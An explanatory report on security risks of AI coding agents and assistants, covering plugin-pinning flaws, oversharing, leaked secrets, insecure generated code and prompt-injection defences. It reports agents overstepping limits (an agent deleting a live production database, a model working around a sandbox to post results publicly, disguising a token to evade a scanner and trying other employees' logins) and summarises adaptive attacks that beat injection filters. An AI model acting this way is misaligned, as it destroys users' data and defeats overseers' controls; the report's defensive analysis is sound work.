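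### Plugin4Shell: pinned plugins that could change

A narrow token limits the damage an add-on can do, but it would be better to prevent an approved add-on from turning malicious later. Plugin marketplaces try to do this by pinning each add-on to the version a reviewer approved. Git, the program most developers use to store code, gives each saved version a 40-character identifier called a commit hash, and the marketplace records the hash of the approved version. If the author later publishes malicious code, that version will have a different hash, and the agent should ignore it.

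On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version from Git but didn't check which version they received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch (a separate line of work) the same name as the pinned identifier, and Git would then deliver the branch. The agent installed the attacker's code and reported it as the approved version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

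The simple fix is for the agent to check what it received against the pin and stop if the two differ (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

AIR calls the attack zero-click because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the victim only needed to have a plugin installed already. But the attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. For a plugin that people had already installed, the attacker also had to wait until the marketplace moved the pin to a newer version, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains. An author can prompt the marketplace to move the pin by submitting a harmless improvement for approval.

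The attack also depended on where the code was stored. GitHub refuses branch names that look like commit identifiers, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers may accept them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this rule in its response about Copilot, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins stored elsewhere. The researchers' argument is stronger because GitHub's rule protects only plugins on its own site, and Copilot could check a plugin's version wherever it is stored. The rule also did not protect Gemini CLI.

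AIR told all four vendors in June, and their responses differed widely:

| Agent | Response | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes did not mention the fix |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August | Change log mentioned the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix by 17 September | No sign of a fix in the change log on 27 September |
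| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity |

The dates and change log details come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which also reports that the flaw had no CVE number as of 18 September. A security team that relies on CVE lists or release notes could easily have missed the Claude Code fix, even though it came within weeks of AIR's report.

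AIR exaggerates when it calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents, since the Amazon Q attack and tool poisoning both exploited the supply chain a year earlier. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected. The existence of the flaw is well supported, because Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response.

Even a correctly checked pin covers only the code that the agent downloads. If a plugin connects to a remote MCP server, the server's owner can change its tools and descriptions without changing the pinned files, so a reviewer would have to decide whether to trust the owner as well as the code.

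### How common are malicious add-ons?

The largest count, a 2026 analysis cited by Trent, covered nearly 100,000 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16 percent. If a company's employees installed 1,000 different skills chosen at random from that collection, one or two would probably be malicious. But real users don't choose at random, and the analysis may have missed skills whose malicious purpose was well hidden. More than half of the 157 came from a single attacker, so a few people could quickly raise or lower the rate.

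A study by the security firm Snyk found much higher rates, with at least one critical problem in 13.4 percent of the skills it examined and some security flaw in more than a third. The two results are compatible because Snyk also counted problems such as exposed secrets, which an honest author can cause by accident. Its figures are useful for estimating how many skills need repair, but not the share that attackers wrote.

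Marketplaces also differ widely, which averages don't show. Own Your AI reports that in January 2026, researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. The skills had been there for three weeks and had been installed more than 9,000 times. The larger analysis later confirmed fewer than half as many, perhaps because ClawHub had already removed these skills or because the analysis covered other marketplaces.

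The number of users matters more than the number of malicious skills. AIR says a single skill it built as a test reached more than 26,000 agents, almost three times the installations of all 341 malicious skills on ClawHub combined. It also says it found 925 skills in use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and that these reached 134,000 agents. Attackers can inflate such totals, so they should be treated with some caution. When malware called GlassWorm spread through Open VSX in 2025, the Eclipse Foundation said bots had contributed to the reported 35,800 downloads.

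These studies counted skills, so the rate for MCP servers could be quite different. A flaw in one popular component can also matter more than many malicious servers that nobody uses. Own Your AI gives the example of mcp-remote, a program that connects assistants to remote MCP servers and had been downloaded 437,000 times. A critical flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, let attackers run code on the user's machine.

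## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the assistant?

A company can lose data through its assistant even without a malicious email, repository or plugin. The assistant may show an employee a file that was meant to be private, or use messages that company rules bar it from using. Employees may give it information they should not share. An agent may also delete or publish something during an ordinary task.

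### Files that were open to everyone but hard to find

Oversharing means giving people access to more files than their jobs require. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls it the "single largest data security risk" for organisations deploying Microsoft 365 Copilot. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, blames configuration more than malice. For example, some SharePoint sites are open to the whole company, and some sharing links work for everyone by default. According to older Microsoft advice, people also often upload files without checking who can open the folder.

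Suppose a personnel officer uploaded a spreadsheet of salaries to a SharePoint site in 2021. She thought of the site as her department's, but its creator had given access to a group called "Everyone except external users", so any of the 2,000 employees could have opened the file. For five years nobody outside the department did, because they would have had to know about the site or guess the right search words.

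In 2026 the company buys Copilot. An analyst preparing for his annual review asks it what senior analysts at the company usually earn. The spreadsheet closely matches the meaning of his question, even though it contains none of his words. The file passes the permission check because the analyst belongs to the group, and Copilot answers with a salary range, perhaps with his colleagues' names. He wasn't snooping and may not realise the file was private.

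The failure was in the site's sharing setting and had happened five years earlier. EPC Group, a consultancy that uses a similar salary workbook as its example, points out that deploying Copilot doesn't change how exposed a company's files are, only how hard they are to find. That difficulty had been protecting the file, though nobody had planned it, so the risk rises even though the permissions stay the same.

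Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, makes the same argument in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). Permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, he says, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He also says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He gives no figures, and Zenity sells software for controlling agents. Microsoft has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, so its warning is better evidence that oversharing is common.

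If the personnel officer had instead sent three managers a link that worked for anyone in the company, Copilot could have used the spreadsheet for the managers who clicked it, but not for the analyst. Orchestry, a vendor in this market, explains that such a link gives a person access only after they click it. An administrator who tests Copilot from her own account could therefore find nothing wrong while a colleague can see everyone's pay. Removing a person's direct permission also doesn't disable old links.

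Microsoft offers a weekly scan for overshared files, but Minasyan says the default version covers only the 100 most active SharePoint sites. Hardly anyone visits the site in the example, so the scan would probably miss it. Administrators can scan other sites, but they have to suspect the right ones first. They can also hide a whole site from Copilot, which is quick but doesn't change who can open the files. EPC Group estimates that a full clean-up takes 8 to 16 weeks. It sells that kind of work, but the estimate is plausible for a company with thousands of sites. Microsoft warns that the problem comes back as people create new files and links.

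### A confidentiality rule that Copilot ignored

An administrator can also set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using any document or email that someone has labeled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy. The author sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

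In early 2026 this policy failed for two Outlook folders, Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot Chat summarised confidential messages in them. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. The fix took more than two weeks to reach customers, and on 19 February some still didn't have it.

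The failure therefore lasted about four weeks for some companies. It may have lasted longer, because 21 January may be when customers first noticed the fault, not when it began. In its alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack thinks this bland description helps explain why the alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks.

Microsoft said the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This seems correct, since the messages were in the user's own folders. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to accept because the policy existed to keep Copilot away from these messages and failed to do so.

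The more likely harm would have come later, if a user had asked Copilot for a project update and forwarded the result without noticing that part of it came from a confidential message. An attack like EchoLeak could also have stolen the confidential text. Nobody has reported either, but Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations.

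Office365ITPros asks how Microsoft tests its software, since confidential emails naturally end up in Sent Items and that folder looks easy to test. This is a strong criticism. A customer could have run the same test by putting one labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it. But Microsoft can change the service at any time. As the cloud specialist Harry Mylonas told The Stack, "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push", so the customer would have to keep repeating the test.

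Even a working policy of this kind covers only messages that someone has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft is planning a control for unlabelled sensitive material, which would apply to answers from Copilot Cowork. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

### What employees paste into assistants

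Employees also give company data to assistants. Someone may paste a contract into a chatbot to get a summary, or an error log to find the cause of a bug, without noticing a password in the log. An employer that has approved the tool can agree with the vendor on how the data is stored and used, and may have a record of what staff entered. When an employee uses a personal account on an unapproved tool, the employer usually has no such agreement or record, so it may never learn what data left the company.

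Good figures on covert use of AI at work are scarce. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* mentions that almost a third of workers use AI covertly, but the origin of the number is unclear. It also cites Netskope on violations of company policy. Netskope sells security products, and its figures depend on who its customers are and what it counts as a violation. Some violations may expose nothing confidential, since a policy might forbid pasting even a published press release. Surveys may undercount covert use, because people who hide it at work may not admit it to a researcher. The practice is probably common, but neither kind of figure shows how much confidential material employees disclose.

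Some employers respond with a ban. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the European Parliament barred AI tools on staff devices because of concerns about data sent to the cloud. This prevents disclosure through those devices, but employees can still enter work data into AI tools on their personal phones.

### Secrets in published code

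Developers sometimes publish code that contains secrets, such as passwords or keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34 percent more than the year before. Commits that named Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for all public commits.

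That comparison group includes commits made with other assistants. GitGuardian identifies AI help from the information attached to a commit, so it counts code copied from a chatbot without disclosure as human work. Claude Code's users may also have differed from other developers, for example in experience or in the kind of software they wrote. Commit size could explain much of the gap, because from April Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines, which would double the leaks if the number of secrets per line were the same.

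In GitGuardian's monthly figures, Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December it had fallen to 13, roughly the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the difference in commit size also shrank towards the end of the year.

GitGuardian's yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent, because a yearly average of 3.2 percent can't be higher than the peak month's 3.1 percent (31 per 1,000). GitGuardian may have calculated them differently. The evidence still supports a higher leak rate in mid-2025, but the December figure is a better guide to newer versions than the yearly average.

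GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, and its report ends with an offer of a free trial, so it benefits if readers think leaks are common and growing. But it also published the December figure, which weakens its headline. On its web page for the report, the company warns against treating the gap as simply a failure of the tool, because developers control what they commit.

Connecting an assistant to other services creates more secrets to leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames popular set-up guides that show users how to put a key in the configuration file. A developer who follows such a guide and publishes the project leaks the key, however good the model is.

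Deleting a leaked key from the project doesn't help if someone has already copied it. The owner has to cancel it, and many don't. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

GitGuardian found that 28 percent of the internal leaks of secrets it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in places such as Slack and the ticketing system Jira. Colleagues often share passwords there while fixing something urgent. Years later, an assistant that searches those messages could show the passwords to anyone with access to the channel.

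### Agents that go beyond the task

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for bookings and payments. The company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. It ran into a problem and, by Crane's account, tried on its own initiative to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

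An AI agent deleted a company's live database and the volume's backups with one request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data and widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

Most of the details come from Crane, and part of his account rests on the agent's "confession" when he asked why it had deleted the database. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked afterwards to explain its actions may produce a plausible story or simply agree with an angry user. The deletion itself is not in doubt, since Railway had to restore the data.

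The model was wrong to delete a volume without asking, since nothing in a routine staging task called for it. But the error destroyed live data only because the agent had permission to delete it. With a key limited to the staging environment, the same request would have failed. Railway's system made the loss worse by letting one request delete the backups too. A better model might make such requests less often, but the safety of PocketOS's data would still have depended on the model never making one.

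OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that excess access explains less fully. OpenAI was testing an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it instead submitted them through a pull request on GitHub, as the contest's instructions asked participants to do.

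A sandbox should have blocked the submission, but the model searched for about an hour until it found a flaw that let the submission through. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

This error resembles indirect prompt injection without an attacker. The model followed text it had read instead of its instruction about where to post. A filter for malicious instructions would not have flagged the contest's rules, because they were harmless and every other participant was supposed to follow them.

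In another task, the model disguised a login token so a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. This purpose was explicit in the model's written reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI paused access after such incidents. It found its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, since each step may look acceptable by itself.

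OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gave no success rate, and the severity ratings were its own. One missed action was a failed attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments, which many companies would consider more serious. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

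### What ordinary access management would prevent

Ordinary access management, which limits people and programs to the permissions they need, would have prevented the salary leak. It would probably have saved PocketOS's database too.

Restricting access would not have prevented the confidential-email bug, since the users were entitled to read their own messages. It also can't stop an employee from pasting a document he needs for his job into an assistant, or from publishing a key he is allowed to use. It can reduce the damage from a published key if the key opens only one system and expires soon.

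OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Opening a pull request requires a GitHub login, so not giving the model one might have kept the results private. But OpenAI had already tried to block outside access, and a model that spends an hour looking for a way around one restriction may also look for someone else's login.

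## Is the code that assistants write less secure?

A coding assistant can also put a company at risk by doing exactly what its user asked. Its code goes into a product, where attackers can find any flaws long after the session has ended. Current assistants often write code that works but is insecure. It is much less clear whether they do this more often than human programmers, because the few direct comparisons used models that are now years out of date.

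### Two early studies

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot about two months after its release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way to complete the code could introduce a particular flaw, such as SQL injection. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each, which gave 1,689 usable programs. The researchers checked each program only for the flaw being tested, using a scanner where possible and reading the code otherwise. About 40 percent of the programs contained that flaw.

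This figure comes from situations the researchers chose because a mistake was likely, so it isn't the share of all Copilot's code that was vulnerable. Most everyday code offers fewer chances to make a mistake. The researchers also didn't check whether the programs worked, and they didn't give the same tasks to people. Their explanation for the flaws is convincing, though. Copilot's model had learned from public code that contained many bugs, and it produced the most likely continuation of the code before it, which isn't necessarily the best one.

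*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared people with and without an assistant. The study gave 47 participants, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 formed a control group without one. Everyone could search the web. On the encryption task, 21 percent of the assistant group wrote a secure solution, compared with 43 percent of the control group. On a database task, 36 percent of the assistant group left their code open to SQL injection, compared with one person, or 7 percent, in the control group. There was no clear difference between the groups on the fifth task, which was in C.

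The abstract describes the assistant group's code as "significantly less secure", which slightly overstates the results. When the researchers pooled all the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because the control group had only 14 people.

On every task, the participants with an assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than the control group did. Within the assistant group, people who wrote insecure solutions trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones. Trust may have led people to skip checks, or people who knew little about security may have both trusted the assistant more and made more mistakes. Working programmers may be warier than these students. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a Snyk survey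 in which 56.4 percent of software professionals said insecure suggestions were common.

Both studies tested assistants that worked differently from today's. The Copilot of 2021 completed code near the cursor, and the assistant in Perry's study often answered requests for C with JavaScript. Today's agents read the whole project, run its tests and revise their work. When *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated some of Pearce's scenarios with a newer version of Copilot, the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54 to 27.25 percent, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

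### How insecure code passes its tests

One of Perry's tasks was to write a function that opens files in a folder called `/safedir` and nowhere else. The assistant often suggested something like this:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
    return None
```

This function checks only how the path is spelled. It would pass the tests a programmer might try, because it opens a report inside the folder and refuses a file in some other folder. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so a path can start with `/safedir` and still lead somewhere else. A symbolic link inside the folder can also lead elsewhere, much as one did in the RoguePilot attack. The safe method is to work out the file's real location first and then check whether it is inside the folder.

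The tests miss the flaw because they use the kinds of path an ordinary user would enter, not the unexpected inputs an attacker would look for. Of the participants with the assistant, 12 percent solved this task securely, compared with 29 percent of those without it. Perry and colleagues note that most participants who got it right already knew about the problem or found it while searching the web, which those with an assistant may have done less.

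Some security flaws don't affect a program's output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rebuilt the password check in Django, a popular toolkit for websites. The secure version does some otherwise unnecessary work when an account has no usable password, so that every failed login takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately. It correctly rejected the login, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed. A test that checks only whether the login succeeds can't detect this flaw.

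### Scoring working code and secure code separately

Newer benchmarks therefore test separately whether code works and whether it is secure. In *BaxBench* (2025), models write the server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark counts a program as insecure if an attack on it succeeds, which is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for about 60 percent of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against more than half of each model's working programs.

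The security company Veracode uses a simpler test. Models complete short pieces of code that can be written securely or insecurely, and a scanner checks the result for the known flaw. In Veracode's 2025 report, which covered more than 100 models, 45 percent of the completions were insecure. As in Pearce's study, Veracode chose tasks that carry a security risk, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary code.

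SusVibes, a benchmark from Zhao's team, comes closest to the way people use coding agents. It consists of 186 features from real Python projects, each of which a human developer once wrote with a security flaw that the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to rebuild it, without mentioning the flaw. They then ran the project's own tests, including those that check for the old flaw. SWE-agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but only 11.8 percent of its solutions were both working and secure.

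Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of secure solutions only to 15.1 percent. When the agent had to identify the likely flaws itself, 14.5 percent of its solutions were secure, but the share that worked fell to 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes focused on security and neglected other requirements.

The security firm Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes on new products. The table shows how the scores have changed. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

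| Agent and model | Tested by | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | Endor Labs, February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | Endor Labs, by September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
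| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Endor Labs, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | Endor Labs, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The later figures come from two posts by Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The second post gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9 percent, a difference of about one task.

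Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits if agents look unsafe. But its results are close to the academic ones where they overlap. Zhao's team also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and found that 5.9 percent of its solutions were secure, while Endor Labs found 6.1 percent.

Memorisation is a more serious problem for these scores. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training and repeat them without recognising the danger. Endor Labs checks for this and removes the solutions it confirms as copied or remembered, which reduced Opus 5's secure score from 46.4 to 32.4 percent. The checks are imperfect, and *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that an earlier version of them missed some cheating, which inflated some scores. However, the company did not confirm any cheating by GPT-6 Astra, which still scored far above the models from early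 2026, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The best secure score on the table from Compagna's company rose from 24 to 37 percent between April and September, so he seems too harsh in calling progress on security slow. But more than half of the best agent's working solutions still had the old flaw. Results were similar on another benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where the best agent's solutions were both correct and secure in 23.8 percent of cases.

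The choice of framework can affect security as much as the choice of agent. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web application and ran 33 attacks against the results. They concluded that the scores mostly reflected the framework. Some frameworks protect against common attacks by default, so an agent can produce a fairly safe program with them even if it takes no security measures of its own.

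### Flaws in real projects

Benchmarks can't show how many flaws end up in software that people use. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined code that Copilot had written for real projects, checking for every type of weakness the researchers' tools could identify. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that 24.5 percent of the JavaScript pieces in that study had security issues. Because the code came from real projects, this figure is more representative than Pearce's 40 percent. But it covers only code that could be identified as Copilot's, from versions that are now old, and it doesn't show how often human code in the same projects had similar problems.

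For their Vibe Security Radar, researchers at Georgia Tech trace published CVEs to the commits that introduced the flaws, then check those commits for signs that an AI tool helped write them, such as a co-author line. By the spring of 2026 they had confirmed several dozen CVEs in which an AI tool had helped write the flawed code.

That is a tiny share of the tens of thousands of CVEs published each year, but it is certainly an undercount. Many developers leave no trace of the assistant they used, a problem that GitGuardian's study of leaked secrets also had. Much company software never gets CVEs, and people may take years to find a flaw in new code. A rising count could also mean only that more people use assistants. To compare AI and human code, the researchers would need to know how much of each there is and how closely people have searched each for flaws. The project is better evidence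 that AI-written flaws reach published software than of how common they are.

### Packages that don't exist

Assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, using plausible but invented names. Installing such a package normally fails, but anyone can register an unused name on a public registry such as npm. If an attacker has already registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

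Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open models did not exist. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43 percent of the invented names came up every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can ask a popular model common questions, note the invented names it repeats and register them.

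The models in that study are now old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower. The rates also don't capture how agents change the risk. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, but once an attacker has registered the name, the install succeeds. If the agent can install packages without approval, the code may run before anyone checks the name.

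According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found package names that assistants had invented, and developers installed the packages once someone had registered them. This demonstrates every step of the attack except the malicious code. It doesn't show that criminals have used the method successfully, and reports that they have need careful checking, because a malicious package with a believable name may have been meant to catch typing errors or imitate a real package. To attribute it to an invented name, an investigator would need evidence that a model suggested the name before the attacker registered it, or that a victim installed the package on an assistant's advice.

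### Would people have done better?

The SusVibes scores are low, but the human developers who first wrote those features would have scored zero, because the benchmark includes a feature only if a person's original version worked and failed the security tests. An agent that solves 37 percent of the tasks securely avoids more than a third of the mistakes those people made. The scores don't show whether agents or people write safer code, because the benchmark leaves out every feature that people wrote securely the first time, and agents might make new mistakes there. A fair comparison would give the same mix of tasks to agents and experienced developers and check the results for all kinds of flaws.

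The older experiments with people got different results. Perry's participants did worse with an assistant on four of five tasks, while Sandoval and colleagues found only about 10 percent more security bugs among people who used one to write C. These results are partly compatible, because C was the only language in which Perry's team found no clear difference. The experiments give some reason to think that early assistants made code slightly less secure, but they provide almost no information about current assistants, because both used models much weaker than today's.

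Even if assistants make mistakes at the same rate as people, they can increase the total number of flaws by helping people write more code. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) cites an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, in which an assistant reduced the median time to build a feature by 30.7 percent. Developers who spent all the saved time writing code would produce about 44 percent more code and, at the same rate of flaws per line, about 44 percent more flaws. For the total to stay the same, flaws per line would have to fall by 30.7 percent. Developers may spend some of the saved time on reviewing, testing or meetings, so the 44 percent increase is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

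Models can also find and repair flaws, including those in old code written by people. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, and the best model scored 80.36 percent in November. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* measures how many of the flaws in an application's code a model finds and how many of its warnings are correct. Its top score was 35.58. The two scores aren't comparable, and only *CyberBench* tests repairs. Its results suggest that models can do useful repair work, but neither benchmark measures how often companies use models this way or whether the repairs keep up with the new code.

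The net effect is therefore unknown. The total number of new flaws has probably risen, because assistants produce so much more code and there is no sign in the benchmarks that it is secure enough to offset the increase. The number that attackers can exploit may have risen less, or fallen, in companies that also have models check everything before release.

The security of the code depends heavily on how closely people review it, and reviewing it can cost far more than writing it. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions in Endor Labs' test for about $10 each, but that human review of all 200 tasks would cost about $7,800, or $39 per task. He argues that someone has to read every solution because the secure ones can't be recognised in advance. This is slightly exaggerated, since scanners and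 security tests can catch some flaws cheaply, and his company sells tools for doing so. But reviewers are strongly tempted to approve code without reading it when all the tests pass, and more than half of the code that passed in Endor Labs' test was insecure.

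## Which defences work, and what do they leave open?

A planted email has to get past several defences before it can do harm. A filter may catch it, the model may ignore its instructions, the assistant may lack access to anything valuable, a person may refuse the action, or the network may block stolen data from leaving. The first two are meant to keep the model from obeying the attacker, while the other three limit the damage if it does. The evidence favours those three, though they have also failed in real products.

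### Injection filters and trained models

An injection filter scans incoming text for planted instructions, usually with a small model trained on known attacks. It is easy to add because the main model stays the same. However, a filter strict enough to catch attacks worded like routine office messages will also block some harmless messages. Training the main model to ignore planted instructions avoids this problem, but it only reduces how often the model follows them.

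Developers have mostly tested both defences against fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a real attacker would study the defence and adapt the attack to it. Most of the 14 researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to succeed against each. In their automated methods, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better attack. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

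Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The table shows how attacks got past them.

| Defence | What it does | What successful attacks did | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Much the same as attacks on unprotected models | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required | Over 95% |
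| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | Imitated the system's own instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection when it works as an agent | Varied the wording until it worked | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text for signs of an attack | Read like ordinary workplace rules | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for signs of an attack | Read like ordinary workplace rules | 71% |
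| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the incoming text distracts a model from a dummy task | Redefined the user's task without openly replacing it | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Took effect only in the real run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2 percent, and when Nasr's team tried a standard set of fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate was as low as 1 percent. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, which were meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model, did no better. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already tested eight other defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past each of them more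 than half the time.

These rates are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. The program attacking the filters also had information about how suspicious each attempt looked, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant normally lacks. But the people in the competition had only limited feedback, and they found a working attack for every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69 percent. An attacker can also buy a licence for a commercial assistant and practise on his own copy.

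Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful because they stop some careless attacks using few resources. Newer products may also be harder to fool. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models with their safeguards on. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would withstand attacks adapted to them.

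### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Limiting what an assistant can access works no matter how the attacker words the email. In the GitHub case, an access token limited to one public repository would have kept the private ones safe even though the model followed the instructions in the planted issue.

An experiment with decoy keys gives some idea of how much narrow permissions and early expiry help. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 packages, bots tried half of the Amazon keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes, so making the keys expire after an hour would not have stopped any of these attempts.

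Short expiry times and restricted permissions can limit what a thief does with a stolen key. In an experiment with keys that anyone could download, the OpenAI keys were used for some early tests, then lay idle for weeks before someone emptied the account in under a day. Keys that lasted a day would have expired by then. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used any of these to run a model. A thief who gets a key through an assistant faces the same limits.

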